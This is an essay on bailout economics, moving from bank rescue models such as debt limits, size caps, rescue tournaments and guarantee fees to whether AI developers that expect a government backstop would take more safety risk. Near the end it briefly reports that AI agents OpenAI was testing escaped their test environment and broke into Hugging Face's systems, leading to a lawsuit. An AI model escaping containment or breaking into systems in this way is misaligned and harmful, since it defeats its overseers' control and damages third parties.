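In the rescue game, the authority needs forty years to recover the loss from refusing a rescue. A debt limit that reduces the losses lenders suffer and pass on might lower the cost of a collapse from 30 to 20, while a rescue still costs 10. Refusing then costs 10 more than rescuing. A ban that owners believe costs 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 a year, compared with 2.0 when they expect a rescue, so the authority saves 1.0 a year and recovers its loss in ten years. The limit can therefore help even when a collapse still costs much more than a rescue.

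The debt limit is a ratio, so a firm that doubles both its debt and its assets still complies. But the collapse of a firm twice as large may cost society three times as much, because the firm would dump more assets on the market at once. A collapse would then cost 60 and a rescue 20, and the authority would again need forty years to recover the cost of a refusal. A firm deciding whether to grow has no reason to consider these added costs unless a tax gives it one.

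Chari and Kehoe would make the debt limit tightest when bankruptcies would waste the most. That is usually in bad times, when firms find it hardest to raise money from shareholders, so firms would have to prepare in advance. In their model, the limit also makes bankruptcy rarer, which means lenders have to pay managers more for the same effort.

### Breaking up firms before a crisis

Macey and Holdcroft (2011) argue in *Failure Is an Option* that regulation of this kind has already failed. They think politicians will always rescue a giant bank, whether or not it is good policy, because voters in a panic would replace anyone who refused. They conclude that the only believable commitment is to have no giant banks. Under their rule, no American financial institution could owe more than 5% of the target size of the federal deposit insurance fund, a limit of about $3.1 billion when they wrote.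 A larger institution would have to shrink or let the government break it up.

The proposal ties the limit on bank size to the insurance fund's target size, partly because Congress could not raise that target quietly. A larger fund needs higher insurance premiums, so every bank would pay for letting the biggest ones grow. The limit depends on the target rather than the fund's balance because the balance falls in a crisis, and a limit tied to it would force banks to shrink at the worst moment.

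Macey and Holdcroft accept that breaking up large banks would lose some economies of scale, but believe the savings from avoided bailouts would make up for the loss. One objection to their proposal is that competition law exists to keep prices low and has nothing to do with financial stability. They reply that they are proposing a new law for financial institutions, where stability has long been a central concern.

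A more serious problem is that small banks can fail together. The first $40 billion that customers withdrew from Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 was about thirteen times the proposed limit. Under the rule, dozens of small banks would have held that money. If they had all served technology companies and bought the same long-term securities, they might have failed the same weekend, and the authorities would have faced much the same choice. Macey and Holdcroft argue that giant banks encourage others to copy them, so breaking them up might reduce copying. But Acharya and Yorulmazer found that small banks have the stronger incentive to herd.

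Authorities would also be tempted to suspend a size limit in a crisis, since they often deal with a failing bank by merging it with a stronger one. Legislators have preferred much looser limits. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed that no bank have more than 10% of the market for loans or deposits. The Dodd-Frank Act sets a limit of 10% of the liabilities of all financial institutions, which would allow ten firms to share the whole market.

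### Rescuing the better performer

When several large banks are in trouble, few people believe that the authority will let them all fail. Philippon and Wang (2021) agree in *Let the Worst One Fail*, but argue that not every bank can count on help. The authority may have to spend a certain amount yet still be free to choose which banks get it.

They start from a banking system in which healthy banks can take over the customers of failed ones. The economy then depends on how much capital the banks have in total, and in a crisis the authority fills the gap with an amount *M*. If it divides *M* equally between two banks, a bank that loses another 1 raises *M* by 1 and gets half of it back. Philippon and Wang would instead give

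*M*/2 + Δ to the bank that did better, and *M*/2 − Δ to the bank that did worse.

The total is still *M*, whatever the bonus Δ, but coming first is now worth 2Δ more than coming second. If Δ is 5 and a little more caution raises a bank's chance of coming first by one percentage point, that caution earns the bank an extra 0.1 on average in a crisis. Philippon and Wang prove that at exactly one value of Δ both banks choose the level of caution that is best for society. With many banks, the authority can reward those above the median and penalise those below it. Economists call such a contest a *tournament*. The comparison between banks is essential. In an earlier draft, Philippon and Wang show that no credible scheme prevents banks from taking as much risk as they can if support depends only on a bank's own results.

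We can apply this to the two firms that took risks together when help reached everyone. As before, a severe slump ruins both firms, and a milder one ruins only risky firms. Suppose that if one firm fails alone, the other takes over its business and the failed firm's owners get nothing. If both fail, the authority spends 20 to keep both businesses running and gives control of them to the owners of the firm that lost less. Those owners keep 8 and the others get nothing. If the firms lost equally, the authority draws lots.

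| | Firm B safe | Firm B risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A safe** | 9.7, 9.7 | 9.9, 8.8 |
| **Firm A risky** | 8.8, 9.9 | 9.6, 9.6 |

If both firms are safe, each has an even chance of rescue in a severe slump. If A alone switches to the risky plan, its chance falls to zero because it will have lost more than B. A would also fail alone in a milder slump. If B is risky, A still does better with the safe plan, since it survives the milder slump and is certain to be rescued in the severe one. Each firm therefore prefers the safe plan whatever the other does, so both taking risks is no longer an equilibrium. Drawing lots after every joint failure would also deter A from taking risks here, but when B is risky, the safe plan's advantage would be only 0.1 instead of 0.3.

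Letting both firms collapse would cost 60, so keeping a promise to save nobody would cost the authority an extra 40. Under the ranking it spends 20 whichever owners it favours, so it loses nothing by choosing the better performer. Unlike the delay that Nosal and Ordoñez describe, the ranking works even when everybody knows that the crisis is general. But the authority also loses nothing by choosing the worse performer, and might do so if that firm's managers have friends in government. Publishing the ranking would at least give the better firm's owners grounds for complaint.

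The authority also has to measure performance during the crisis. In good years the risky plan pays 11 and the safe one 10, so a ranking based on those years would reward the wrong firm. Philippon and Wang cite evidence that differences between banks' returns began only after the end of 2006 to predict how the banks would fare in the 2007–09 crisis. They also warn that banks might manipulate their figures or harm their rivals.

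Limits on punishment can weaken the contest. If the authority cannot take money from the bank that did worse, the most it can do is give everything to the bank that did better. The largest possible gap between first and second place is then 12 if it has 12 to distribute, and 4 if it has 4. A rich government can therefore provide stronger incentives than a poor one, contrary to the usual view that a rich government makes banks reckless. A poor government could instead collect equal payments from all banks beforehand and return them according to rank.

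#### Unequal banks, few substitutes and collusion

A bonus of 1 is a tenth of the assets of a bank with 10 and a hundredth of those of a bank with 100, so the large bank has less reason to compete for it. The authority cannot raise the bonus for one of them alone, because one bank's gain is the other's loss. Philippon and Wang suggest giving the large bank's result extra weight, so that added caution raises its chance of winning by more. But with too much weight, the large bank wins regardless of how it behaves. In their two-bank example, if a careful bank's assets keep 90% of their value in the worst crisis and luck adds at most 10 percentage points, the method fails when one bank is more than 11% larger than the other. An authority with many banks could compare those of similar size, but few banks are close in size to the largest ones.

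The authority must also be able to do without the bank that did worse. If only that bank knows the borrowers in a region, or runs an essential service, the authority will want to save it however badly it has performed. The easier banks are to replace, the less the authority loses by following the rule, and it may still follow the rule if it can bear a small loss. Philippon and Wang would therefore require more than one or two banks to be able to provide a service such as the clearing of short-term loans between financial firms, even if a single provider would be cheaper. Officials may also find it easier to keep a promise to reward a strong bank than a threat to punish a weak one, because the strong bank will protest if they break the promise. If they rely on rewards, however, the bailouts have to be larger.

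Mergers help the authority do without a weak bank by wiping out its owners and transferring its business to a stronger bank, with public support if necessary. In one version of the model, this gives banks the right incentives as long as mergers cost less than a certain amount. If they cost even slightly more, the authority prefers to save the weak bank as it is, and moral hazard returns in full. The takeover of Credit Suisse resembled such a merger, except that the weaker bank's owners kept some value. It also left Switzerland without a second bank of that size to compare with UBS.

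Links between banks can undermine the contest if rescue money can flow from one bank to another. The cheapest way to stabilise the system may then be to pay the most connected bank, whatever its rank, which would let that bank take as much risk as it likes. Philippon and Wang propose stopping banks from using rescue money mainly to repay other banks. The 2023 version of *Let the Worst One Fail* adds that the contest also works well when banks take risks because they are too optimistic.

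Rivals could also agree not to compete and both take the risk. In the example they would gain nothing by this, since each firm gets 9.7 if both are safe and 9.6 if both are risky. If the winner kept 10 instead of 8, those values would be 9.75 and 9.8, so both would gain slightly. Each would then be tempted to cheat by staying safe, because a safe firm with a risky rival would get 10.0. Two firms that could watch each other's investments might still sustain the agreement, since either could return to the safe plan as soon as the other did. A larger prize therefore gives each firm more reason to be careful on its own, but also makes collusion more attractive.

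### Harsh terms for owners

An authority with only one firm to rescue cannot reward a rival, but it can decide how much the owners keep. If the owners were certain of a rescue, cutting their retained value *R* from 8 to 6 would not be enough, since the risky plan would still be worth 10.0 to them and the safe plan 9.8. If *R* is below about 4.67, they prefer the safe plan, and the authority can rescue the firm every time at an expected cost of 0.5. In practice it should set *R* lower still, because it may not know exactly what the risky plan pays. If success paid 11.5 instead of 11, the owners would choose the safe plan only if *R* were below 2. If it paid 12, harsh terms could not deter them, because they would choose the risky plan even without a rescue.

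Harsh terms for owners also leave creditors with little reason to charge for risk. Dovis and Kirpalani (2019), in *Rules without Commitment*, describe a bank whose owner gets nothing after a failure, while a rescue repays lenders a share *s* of their money. If the bank succeeds with probability *q*, lenders who put in 1 and can observe the owner's effort ask for

(1 − (1 − *q*)*s*) / *q*

in return. When *q* is 0.8, this is 1.25 if they expect to recover nothing after a failure and 1.125 if they expect to recover half. The owner then works up to the point where

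*v*′(*e*) = *q*′(*e*) × (*H* − *s*).

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, *q*′(*e*) is the amount by which that effort raises the chance of success, and *H* is what a successful project earns. If *H* is 2 and lenders expect to recover half their money, the reward for effort falls by a quarter. The owner receives no rescue money, but part of the benefit from a safer bank now goes to whoever would have paid for the rescue. An authority that relies on harsh terms therefore also needs a bail-in or a limit on debt.

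The terms also tend to soften once a crisis arrives. Suppose the owners can delay a rescue, and a delay has a one in ten chance of ending in collapse. Insisting on harsh terms then costs society 0.1 × 20 = 2 on average, whereas giving in mostly moves money from taxpayers to owners. The owners have already chosen their plan, so the authority has little to gain from being strict. Acharya and Yorulmazer also worry that owners with too small a stake will run a rescued bank badly, which is another reason to leave them a share.

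Officials may also want strong banks to accept help, so that accepting it does not mark a bank as weak. In 2008 the US authorities gave capital to banks such as J.P. Morgan that did not need it, and many people interpreted this as an attempt to hide the weak banks among the strong. According to Philippon and Wang, regulators had to force some of the healthier banks to take the money. Severe terms would have made those banks even more reluctant. An authority can better resist the pressure to offer mild terms if the law lets it take the shares without the owners' consent.

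### Charging for the guarantee

If a rescue is likely anyway, the authority can charge for it beforehand. A rescue costs 10, so a fee that matched the risk would be 0.5 under the safe plan and 2.0 under the risky one. Even if the owners were certain of a rescue that left them with 8, the safe plan would be worth 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4 to them and the risky plan 10.4 − 2.0 = 8.4. The fee replaces the extra interest that protected lenders no longer charge.

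A flat fee would raise the same money without changing the owners' choice. If every firm paid 1, the safe plan would be worth 8.9 and the risky plan 9.4. A guarantee fund can therefore be fully funded by fees that don't make firms more careful.

The fee can work even if the authority sometimes misjudges a firm's plan. The owners choose the safe plan if they expect the risky one to add more than 0.5 to their fees. If the authority charges 2.0 when it recognises a risky plan and 0.5 otherwise, it needs to recognise just over one risky plan in three. If it also wrongly charges one safe firm in ten the higher fee, it needs to recognise about 43% of risky plans.

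A mispriced guarantee can be worse than no guarantee. Suppose firms' owners think a rescue is 50% likely and choose the safe plan, at an expected cost to society of 1.0. The authority then introduces a flat fee, and the owners conclude that they have bought a certain rescue. They switch to the risky plan, and the expected cost rises to 2.0, even if the fees cover every payout.

Many insurance funds also set premiums to reach a target balance. Macey and Holdcroft describe how premiums can fall as far as zero as such a fund fills up, then rise after large payouts. Banks would therefore pay least for taking risks after a long calm, and the survivors of a crisis would pay most, for other banks' failures. In 2011, officials forecast that the US fund would not reach its minimum target until 2018.

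Pricing each firm separately also does not account for the risk that firms will fail together. Two safe firms that crowd into the same industry would each still pay 0.5, even though this makes them far more likely to fail together. To discourage this, the authority would have to charge more for risks that many other firms are already taking.

### Authorities whose toughness nobody knows

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an authority would keep a strict rule. In Dovis and Kirpalani's model, some authorities always follow the rule they are given, and others follow it only if that suits them when the time comes. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart until they act. An authority's *reputation* is the probability people assign to its being the kind that always follows the rule.

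Suppose that a strict rule allows creditors nothing, and that officials who break it repay them in full. If the authority's reputation is 20%, creditors expect to recover 80% of their money. Suppose also that a more lenient rule lets creditors recover 60%, which is just lenient enough that even opportunistic officials follow it to protect their reputation. Creditors then expect to recover 60%, so they expect a smaller bailout than under the strict rule. If the authority's reputation were 90%, the strict rule would do better, because creditors would expect to recover only 10%.

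The lenient rule has another advantage when the authority's reputation is low. Both kinds of official behave alike under it, so nobody learns that the authority is weak. A strict rule eventually reveals the opportunists, and after that banks expect a full rescue every time. Dovis and Kirpalani therefore recommend that an authority with a poor reputation allow partial bailouts, and they criticise the Dodd-Frank Act for imposing strict rules soon after the bailouts of 2008 damaged regulators' reputation.

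The evidence on that Act is mixed. After it passed, creditors thought a rescue of the largest American banks was less likely, so they evidently gave the strict rules some weight. But the rules have not yet been tested on a giant American bank, and the model predicts that the damage will come when officials break them.

Dovis and Kirpalani (2020), in *Fiscal Rules, Bailouts, and Reputation in Federal Governments*, find a similar pattern among local governments that hope for help from the central government. Fiscal rules reduce their borrowing if the central government has a good reputation, but increase it if the reputation is poor. Central governments with a poor reputation may still adopt strict rules. *Rules without Commitment* finds that opaque rules help an authority whose reputation is already high, because people can attribute an apparent breach to noise, but that clear rules are better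 when its reputation is low. Constructive ambiguity would then suit authorities with a high reputation, although they need it least.

#### Why acting tough can cause runs

A regulator may also be tough because it lacks money. Shapiro and Skeie (2013), in *Information Management in Banking Crises*, consider a regulator who deals with two troubled banks in succession and who alone knows how costly it is to raise public funds. The second bank's owners and depositors watch what happens to the first. The owners may gamble if they conclude that money is easy to raise, and the depositors may run if they conclude that it is not.

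Suppose the regulator does nothing about a bank. Either the bank is sound, or it is unsound and the regulator finds a rescue too expensive. If *α* is the share of banks that are sound and *z* is the probability that funds are costly, depositors who see no action put the chance that the bank is sound at

*α* / (*α* + *z*(1 − *α*)).

Suppose *α* is 60% and the chance of a downturn is 50%. Depositors earn 5% if all goes well, but recover only 70 cents on the dollar if the bank is unsound and a downturn comes. They stay only if they think the bank is at least 71% likely to be sound. When *z* is 50%, they put that chance at 75% and stay. If the regulator has acted tough and raised *z* to 80%, they put it at 65% and run, although nothing about the bank has changed. The regulator's inaction reassures them less because it may mean only that no money is available.

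Owners, unlike depositors, need to believe that the regulator may be short of funds and would then close a bank that gambled. If gambling would double their profit in good times, they hold back once *z* is above 50%. With these figures, depositors stay as long as *z* is no higher than 60%, so both groups behave well only in the narrow range between 50% and 60%.

A regulator may therefore act against its immediate preference to influence one of the two groups. A regulator with plenty of money may refuse to help an unsound bank in order to look tough. Shapiro and Skeie think this motive was an important element in the failure of Lehman Brothers, though they admit it is hard to isolate. A regulator with little money may rescue a bank to calm depositors elsewhere. Their example is Ireland, which guaranteed its banks although they were too large for it to support. The guarantee prevented runs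 until the European Union provided help.

Shapiro and Skeie's model has no deposit insurance, but where depositors already trust a guarantee, a regulator can look tougher to bank owners with less risk of a run. It can also publish credible stress tests. Shapiro and Skeie find that regulators are more willing to publish informative tests when markets are pessimistic, because the results can then stop runs on sound banks.

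### Payments that keep banks out of trouble

Some recent work treats an expected payment as a way to prevent crises. Zaretski (2025), in *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts*, studies banks whose managers could steal part of the assets. Depositors lend only if staying in business is worth at least as much to a bank as the theft. If managers could steal a fifth of the assets, staying in business would have to be worth at least 20 to a bank with assets of 100. If it were worth only 18, the bank could hold assets of only 90.

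A promise of future payments worth 2 would let that bank hold 100 again. Zaretski calls such payments *preemptive bailouts*. They go to all banks that are still in business in the next period, and new banks bear the cost by starting with less. The promise makes existing banks more valuable at once, so depositors trust them with more money and fewer shocks turn into crises. In Zaretski's calculations, banks under the best policies hit this borrowing limit about a tenth as often as they would without regulation, and households gain an average of up to 0.75% of their consumption. The payments are more effective if the government can commit to them, because a government that decides afresh each period has little control over how future profits are divided between old banks and new ones.

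Zaretski also finds that minimum capital requirements are generally ineffective. Zaretski's model deals with a different problem from Chari and Kehoe's, which explains the apparent conflict with their case for debt limits. Chari and Kehoe want to reduce the wasteful failures that tempt a government to intervene, whereas Zaretski's banks sometimes borrow too much and sometimes too little. A capital requirement can only make them borrow less, so the regulator needs subsidies as well as taxes.

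Zaretski argues that the payments cause no moral hazard because they go to surviving banks as a group. Limiting payments to survivors is easier in a model where bankers leave the business by chance than in a real crisis. If officials also paid banks that had failed through their own choices, owners would again have a reason to choose the risky plan.

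## Whether AI developers who expect a backstop would take more safety risk

Lenders to an AI developer must judge the chance of a rescue from what companies and officials say, because they have no equivalent of the two-century record of bank rescues.

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" to help finance chips for data centres. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly". She later said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", and on 6 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted these exchanges in two published letters (Senate Banking Committee, 2025; Senator Warren's office, 2026).

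Altman had made a remark that sounded much like Friar's in an interview released the same week, telling the economist Tyler Cowen that the government would end up as AI's "insurer of last resort". In his post of 6 November he explained that he had meant disasters only a government could deal with, such as an attacker using AI to disrupt critical infrastructure, and not a rescue for companies that build too much. He also did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI firms.

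David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI at the time, answered Friar by promising "no federal bailout of AI". The United States had at least five major developers, he wrote, and "If one fails, others will take its place", as Albergotti reported in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (2025). Acharya and Yorulmazer's theory partly supports him, since an authority can easily refuse to rescue one firm when healthy rivals can take over its business. But Sacks promised no bailout for the whole industry, and his reasoning doesn't apply if several developers fail together. Albergotti also cites the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thought the government would naturally provide a backstop if it really believed that winning the AI race against China was a matter of survival.

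Warren wrote to Sacks on 18 November to ask whether officials had prepared an "explicit or implicit backstop" for any AI firm. He had not replied by the end of January, and she wrote to Altman as well, pointing out that he had declined guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not for the industry. Nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturing the equipment they need. A loan guarantee is a backstop because it pays out only if the borrower fails. A tax credit pays out whether or not a project succeeds, so it encourages building without rewarding failure.

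Warren's second letter also explains why people were discussing a rescue. OpenAI had promised to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years and did not expect to make a profit until 2030. Her staff calculated that even if OpenAI met its own sales forecasts, its revenue from 2028 to 2033 would fall $300 billion short of the promised spending. The calculation leaves out about $90 billion that OpenAI hoped to earn in 2026 and 2027, but also every cost other than the promised spending. OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, so if OpenAI failed, many of the losses would fall on the partners' lenders. A government could bail out those lenders and still let OpenAI's owners lose everything.

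### The value of seeming too big to fail

A developer can profit from the expectation of a rescue even if none happens. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay written a few weeks after Friar's interview, Leicht doubts that OpenAI mainly wanted a bailout, which might not restore the trust of investors and the public, and argues that it gains more from the impression that the government could not let it fail. Officials who fear a stock market crash will hesitate to withdraw favourable policies on energy, building permits and copyright. Investors and foreign governments will sign large contracts more readily if they think somebody will back the company. Fannie Mae could borrow cheaply before 2008 because lenders held the same kind of belief.

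In Leicht's account, ambiguity benefits the firm. Corrigan meant vagueness to worry bankers, but an AI developer would like the government to be vague so that lenders can hope for help. Leicht thinks Friar damaged OpenAI's position by speaking openly, because she provoked the administration into ruling out a bailout and made the idea easier to attack.

Leicht gives three reasons to think that the government would not rescue OpenAI. First, the company employs few people, and most of them live in California, whose vote is rarely in doubt. The American carmakers that the government rescued in 2008–09, by contrast, employed many workers in a swing state. Second, other firms could reuse OpenAI's data centres, chips and staff. Third, AI is unpopular, so a politician who bailed out its developers would lose votes at the next election.

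In the rescue game, reusable assets lower the cost of a collapse from 30, and public anger raises the minister's personal cost of a rescue above 10. Both would make a refusal easier to believe. But reusable assets would lower the cost of a collapse by less if several developers failed together and all tried to sell the same chips. Leicht himself finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail without the rest of the industry failing too, since its deals connect it to so many other companies and its failure would shake investors' faith in AI generally.

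The official position had not changed much by December 2026. On 21 October, during a fall in technology shares, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, 2026). If he is right, the government would have little reason to rescue anyone. But his economic forecast does not commit the government to anything if it proves wrong. In July, OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake in the company (The Irish Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026), which would leave the government with losses of its own to avoid.

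Campaigners do not trust the official denials. On 20 November the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, again urged Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). A campaign letter, The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, asks members of Congress for a similar pledge and quotes the president's AI adviser as saying that the country "can't afford to go backwards". These campaigns show that some outsiders consider a bailout possible, but they are much weaker evidence of what developers and their lenders expect.

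### Help with debts and help after an accident

Friar was talking about borrowed money and Altman about disasters. A *financial backstop* supports a developer that cannot pay its debts, perhaps because it built more data centres than its customers need. Under an *accident backstop*, the public pays for harm caused by a developer's AI. The government might compensate the victims of a cyberattack without billing the developer, or keep the developer in business when its victims' claims would otherwise ruin it.

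A financial backstop mainly affects how much a developer builds and how fast. Suppose a data centre has a four in five chance of earning 15% for the year and otherwise becomes worthless. On average it returns 92 cents for each dollar invested. Lenders without protection would charge 30% for that risk, as they do for the risky plan in the rescue game, so nobody would build it with borrowed money. Lenders who were sure of a rescue would charge 4%, and in a good year the developer would make 11% on the money it borrowed.

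A backstop that protects only lenders could still increase the danger to the public if it leads developers to build more data centres. An empty data centre wastes capital but does not injure anyone, so the extra building affects safety only through what developers do with the chips. More computing power lets a developer train more capable models sooner, possibly before anyone has worked out how to test them, and rivals may hurry to keep up.

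A backstop could also make developers more careful. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which either poor profits or an accident can bankrupt a firm. A firm that mainly fears poor profits takes too little care, because care costs money now and brings bankruptcy closer. One that mainly fears an accident may even take too much. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in danger mainly from poor profits, since they are losing money quickly and would lose their investors' support if they fell behind. A financial backstop could relieve some of that pressure. But it would improve safety only if the developer spent the money on care, and cheap loans would make it just as tempting to build more.

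Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI products and so has an interest in the article's recommendation of compulsory insurance for leading developers. The company did not fund the research, and the parts of the argument that matter here come from economists who had no stake in AI insurance.

An accident backstop directly affects a developer's incentive to take care, because it reduces what the developer loses when its own AI does harm. Economists use the term *charity hazard* for taking less care because one expects government relief or rescue after a disaster. A householder who expects flood relief, for example, has less reason to buy insurance or raise the electric sockets.

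### When charity hazard could arise

Trout sets two conditions for charity hazard among the leading AI developers. An AI catastrophe must be large enough to prompt an emergency government response, and people must consider the industry so important to the economy or national security that the government would be willing, or forced, to support it afterwards.

Trout considers the size condition "certainly satisfied" until scientists can rule out more of the dangers experts describe. These include criminals using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and AI agents (programs that act on their own for long periods) disabling power or water supplies. Trout thinks the importance condition is increasingly likely to hold, because American administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as vital to the country's future.

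The conditions concern the government, but charity hazard also requires a company's managers to expect the help and to be choosing between options where it makes a difference. As Sacks remarked, other firms can take a failed one's place, so an industry can be indispensable even if no single firm in it is. A developer may therefore reasonably expect the government to help its victims and save its industry, but let the developer itself go bankrupt.

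Government help for victims does not spare the developer any cost if the government later recovers the money from it. Trout's brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* disaster, in which an explosion on a drilling rig caused a huge oil spill, suggests that the government spared the companies responsible little of the cost, though they relied on its emergency services and funds in the meantime. Trout also counts as bailouts any favourable loans or government contracts that help a developer recover after an accident, though voters may not recognise them as such.

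Bessent has rejected the most direct form of accident backstop, protection from legal claims. In September 2026 he told CNBC that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield", as Pringle reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). He said the companies were asking for one while warning that their products might destroy the world. But the requests Pringle describes were different. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, wanted government help to coordinate and enforce safety standards, and Altman called for governments to put guardrails around the technology. Bessent made a similar point in early October, saying that AI companies must own their risks, according to Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026).

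A refusal to grant legal immunity is easier to keep than a promise not to rescue, because the government only has to leave existing law alone. Granting immunity would require a public decision. But Bessent could hardly promise to leave the victims of a catastrophe without help. A government that cares about them faces Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma, except that the developer, rather than the person who needs relief, can take precautions.

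### What care is worth to a developer

A developer can have too little reason to be careful even if nobody expects a backstop. Someone is *judgment-proof* if they have too few assets to pay for the harm they could cause. A court can't take more than they own, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them too little.

An illustrative calculation separates this problem from charity hazard. None of its figures is an estimate for a real company. Suppose a developer's next model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm to outsiders, and that extra care, such as several more months of testing, would halve that chance. Its owners have $100 billion at stake, and the law makes the developer pay for all the harm it can afford. With all amounts in billions, the care is worth

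0.005 × 500 = 2.5 to society, but only 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 to the owners.

If the owners were certain that the government would rescue the developer after the accident and leave them with half their assets, they would lose 50 instead of 100, and care would be worth 0.25 to them. More generally, care is worth *d* × (*A* − *pR*) to them, where *d* is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *A* is what they have at stake, *p* is the chance of a rescue and *R* is the value they keep in a rescue. If they thought a rescue was only 50% likely, care would be worth 0.375 to them.

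| What the care costs ($ billions) | Worth it for society? | Owners who expect no rescue | Owners certain of a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 | Yes | Take care | Take care |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Yes | Take care | Do not |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Do not | Do not |
| More than 2.5 | No | Do not | Do not |

The backstop changes the owners' choice only if care costs between 0.25 and 0.5, which is a tenth of the range in which society would want them to pay for it. Across four fifths of that range, they refuse to pay whether or not they expect help, because they cannot lose more than they have. Even a perfectly credible promise never to rescue AI developers would not solve this larger problem.

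The proportions change with the size of the accident. If the harm were 100 instead of 500, the owners would bear all of it without a rescue, and care would be worth 0.5 to both them and society. The same rescue would reduce its value to them to 0.25, so the backstop would matter over half of the range. The backstop does the most damage when an accident is serious enough for the government to step in but the harm is not far greater than what the owners can lose.

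The backstop also matters more as developers grow. Owners with 400 at stake would value the care at 2.0, or at 1.0 if they were sure to keep half their stake in a rescue, so the backstop would affect two fifths of the range. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, by Trout's account, and at $852 billion a year later, according to *OpenAI Offers US Government a $42 Billion Slice of Itself* (2026). A larger developer has more to lose, so it has more reason to be careful. But it may also look more indispensable, in which case its owners can expect to keep more of their stake in a rescue.

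A company's valuation is a poor measure of what victims could collect. Much of it reflects hopes of future profit, and most of a start-up's assets are software, reputation and skilled staff, who can leave. After a disaster, the owners might lose hundreds of billions while the victims receive very little. The owners' incentive to take care depends on their own loss, so it may be stronger than the company's bank balance suggests. Trout similarly criticizes the simplest models of judgment-proofness for ignoring the profits that a bankrupt firm will never earn.

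Trout asks which developers could pay a sudden claim of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many start-ups in mid-2025 could not. Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness (being unable to pay damages in full) is not the industry's main problem. However, Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Even the largest technology companies might have difficulty paying $500 billion.

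Large and small developers would also respond to different kinds of help. Suppose the government pays half of the victims' losses in the $500 billion accident and never asks for the money back. A company with $1,000 billion at stake then owes $250 billion instead of $500 billion, so taking care is worth $1.25 billion to it instead of $2.5 billion. A company with $100 billion at stake still owes more than it has, so taking care is still worth $0.5 billion to it. Relief for victims therefore weakens the larger company's incentive to take care but not the smaller one's, which would weaken if the government rescued its owners instead.

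The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that care can also cost the owners of a judgment-proof firm slightly less than the firm spends on it. If an accident happens, the money would have gone to the victims anyway, so the owners lose it only if there is no accident. If the accident risk after taking care is 0.5%, spending 0.4 costs the owners 0.398 on average, so the effect is almost zero for a rare catastrophe.

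The calculation assumes that the developer always has to pay. If its victims could prove their case only half the time, care would be worth 0.25 to owners with 100 at stake, the same as if they were certain of a rescue. Weak liability law can therefore reduce the incentive to take care as much as a backstop does.

### Punishment instead of rescue

An AI disaster might anger voters and officials so much that the developer could expect punishment. After the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, public hostility and stricter regulators did lasting damage to the American and Japanese nuclear industries, and Japan kept nearly all its reactors shut for several years. Trout reasons that charity hazard becomes less likely as the chance of such a backlash rises.

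This argument has limited force for a judgment-proof developer. Owners who expect to lose everything value the care at 0.5, compared with 0.25 if they expect a rescue. No financial penalty can raise that value to the 2.5 that the care is worth to society, because the owners have nothing more to lose. Prison sentences could add to the deterrent, but only if prosecutors can show that particular people broke the law.

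A backlash that brought stricter rules after an accident would hurt careful developers too, so the developer that caused the accident would bear only part of the harm. Each developer therefore has a reason to rely on its rivals' caution.

The government could also let some parties take losses and protect others, as the American authorities did at Silicon Valley Bank. It might let an AI developer's owners lose everything but keep its services running under new owners. The original owners would then have as much reason to be careful as if there were no rescue, but lenders who expected protection would have no reason to ask about safety before lending.

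The response to an accident in July 2026 is one weak piece of evidence. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bessent said that OpenAI's management was responsible. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Officials evidently can take legal action against a developer that many people consider vital to the country.

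However, we cannot infer from the break-in what they would do after a catastrophe. It did not threaten OpenAI's survival, so nobody had to choose between rescuing the company and letting it fail. A state brought the lawsuit, while a rescue would probably come from the federal government, which answers to different voters and worries more about competition with China. The case was also less than three weeks old in early December.

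An accident could even make a developer look more important. Leicht argues that a financial collapse would undermine the case for a bailout, because investors and officials would conclude that AI was worth less than they had thought. A disaster caused by an extremely capable system might convince them that it was worth more. Officials might be furious with the developer and still unwilling to let its team or models fall into other hands.

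### Risks that no rescue could follow

Some people who build AI fear that it could cause human extinction. A backstop does not weaken owners' reason to prevent that, because nobody would be left to give or receive a bailout and owners could not expect to keep anything.

This is correct but makes little difference to the calculation unless extinction is a large part of the risk. If one accident in ten would cause extinction, a rescue could soften only the other nine, and owners certain of a rescue would value the care at 0.275 instead of 0.25. Concern for their own lives and families would also raise the value they place on care, with or without a backstop. However, Trout expects efforts against lesser catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction as well, so a developer that neglects those efforts because it expects a rescue may also become more likely to cause extinction.

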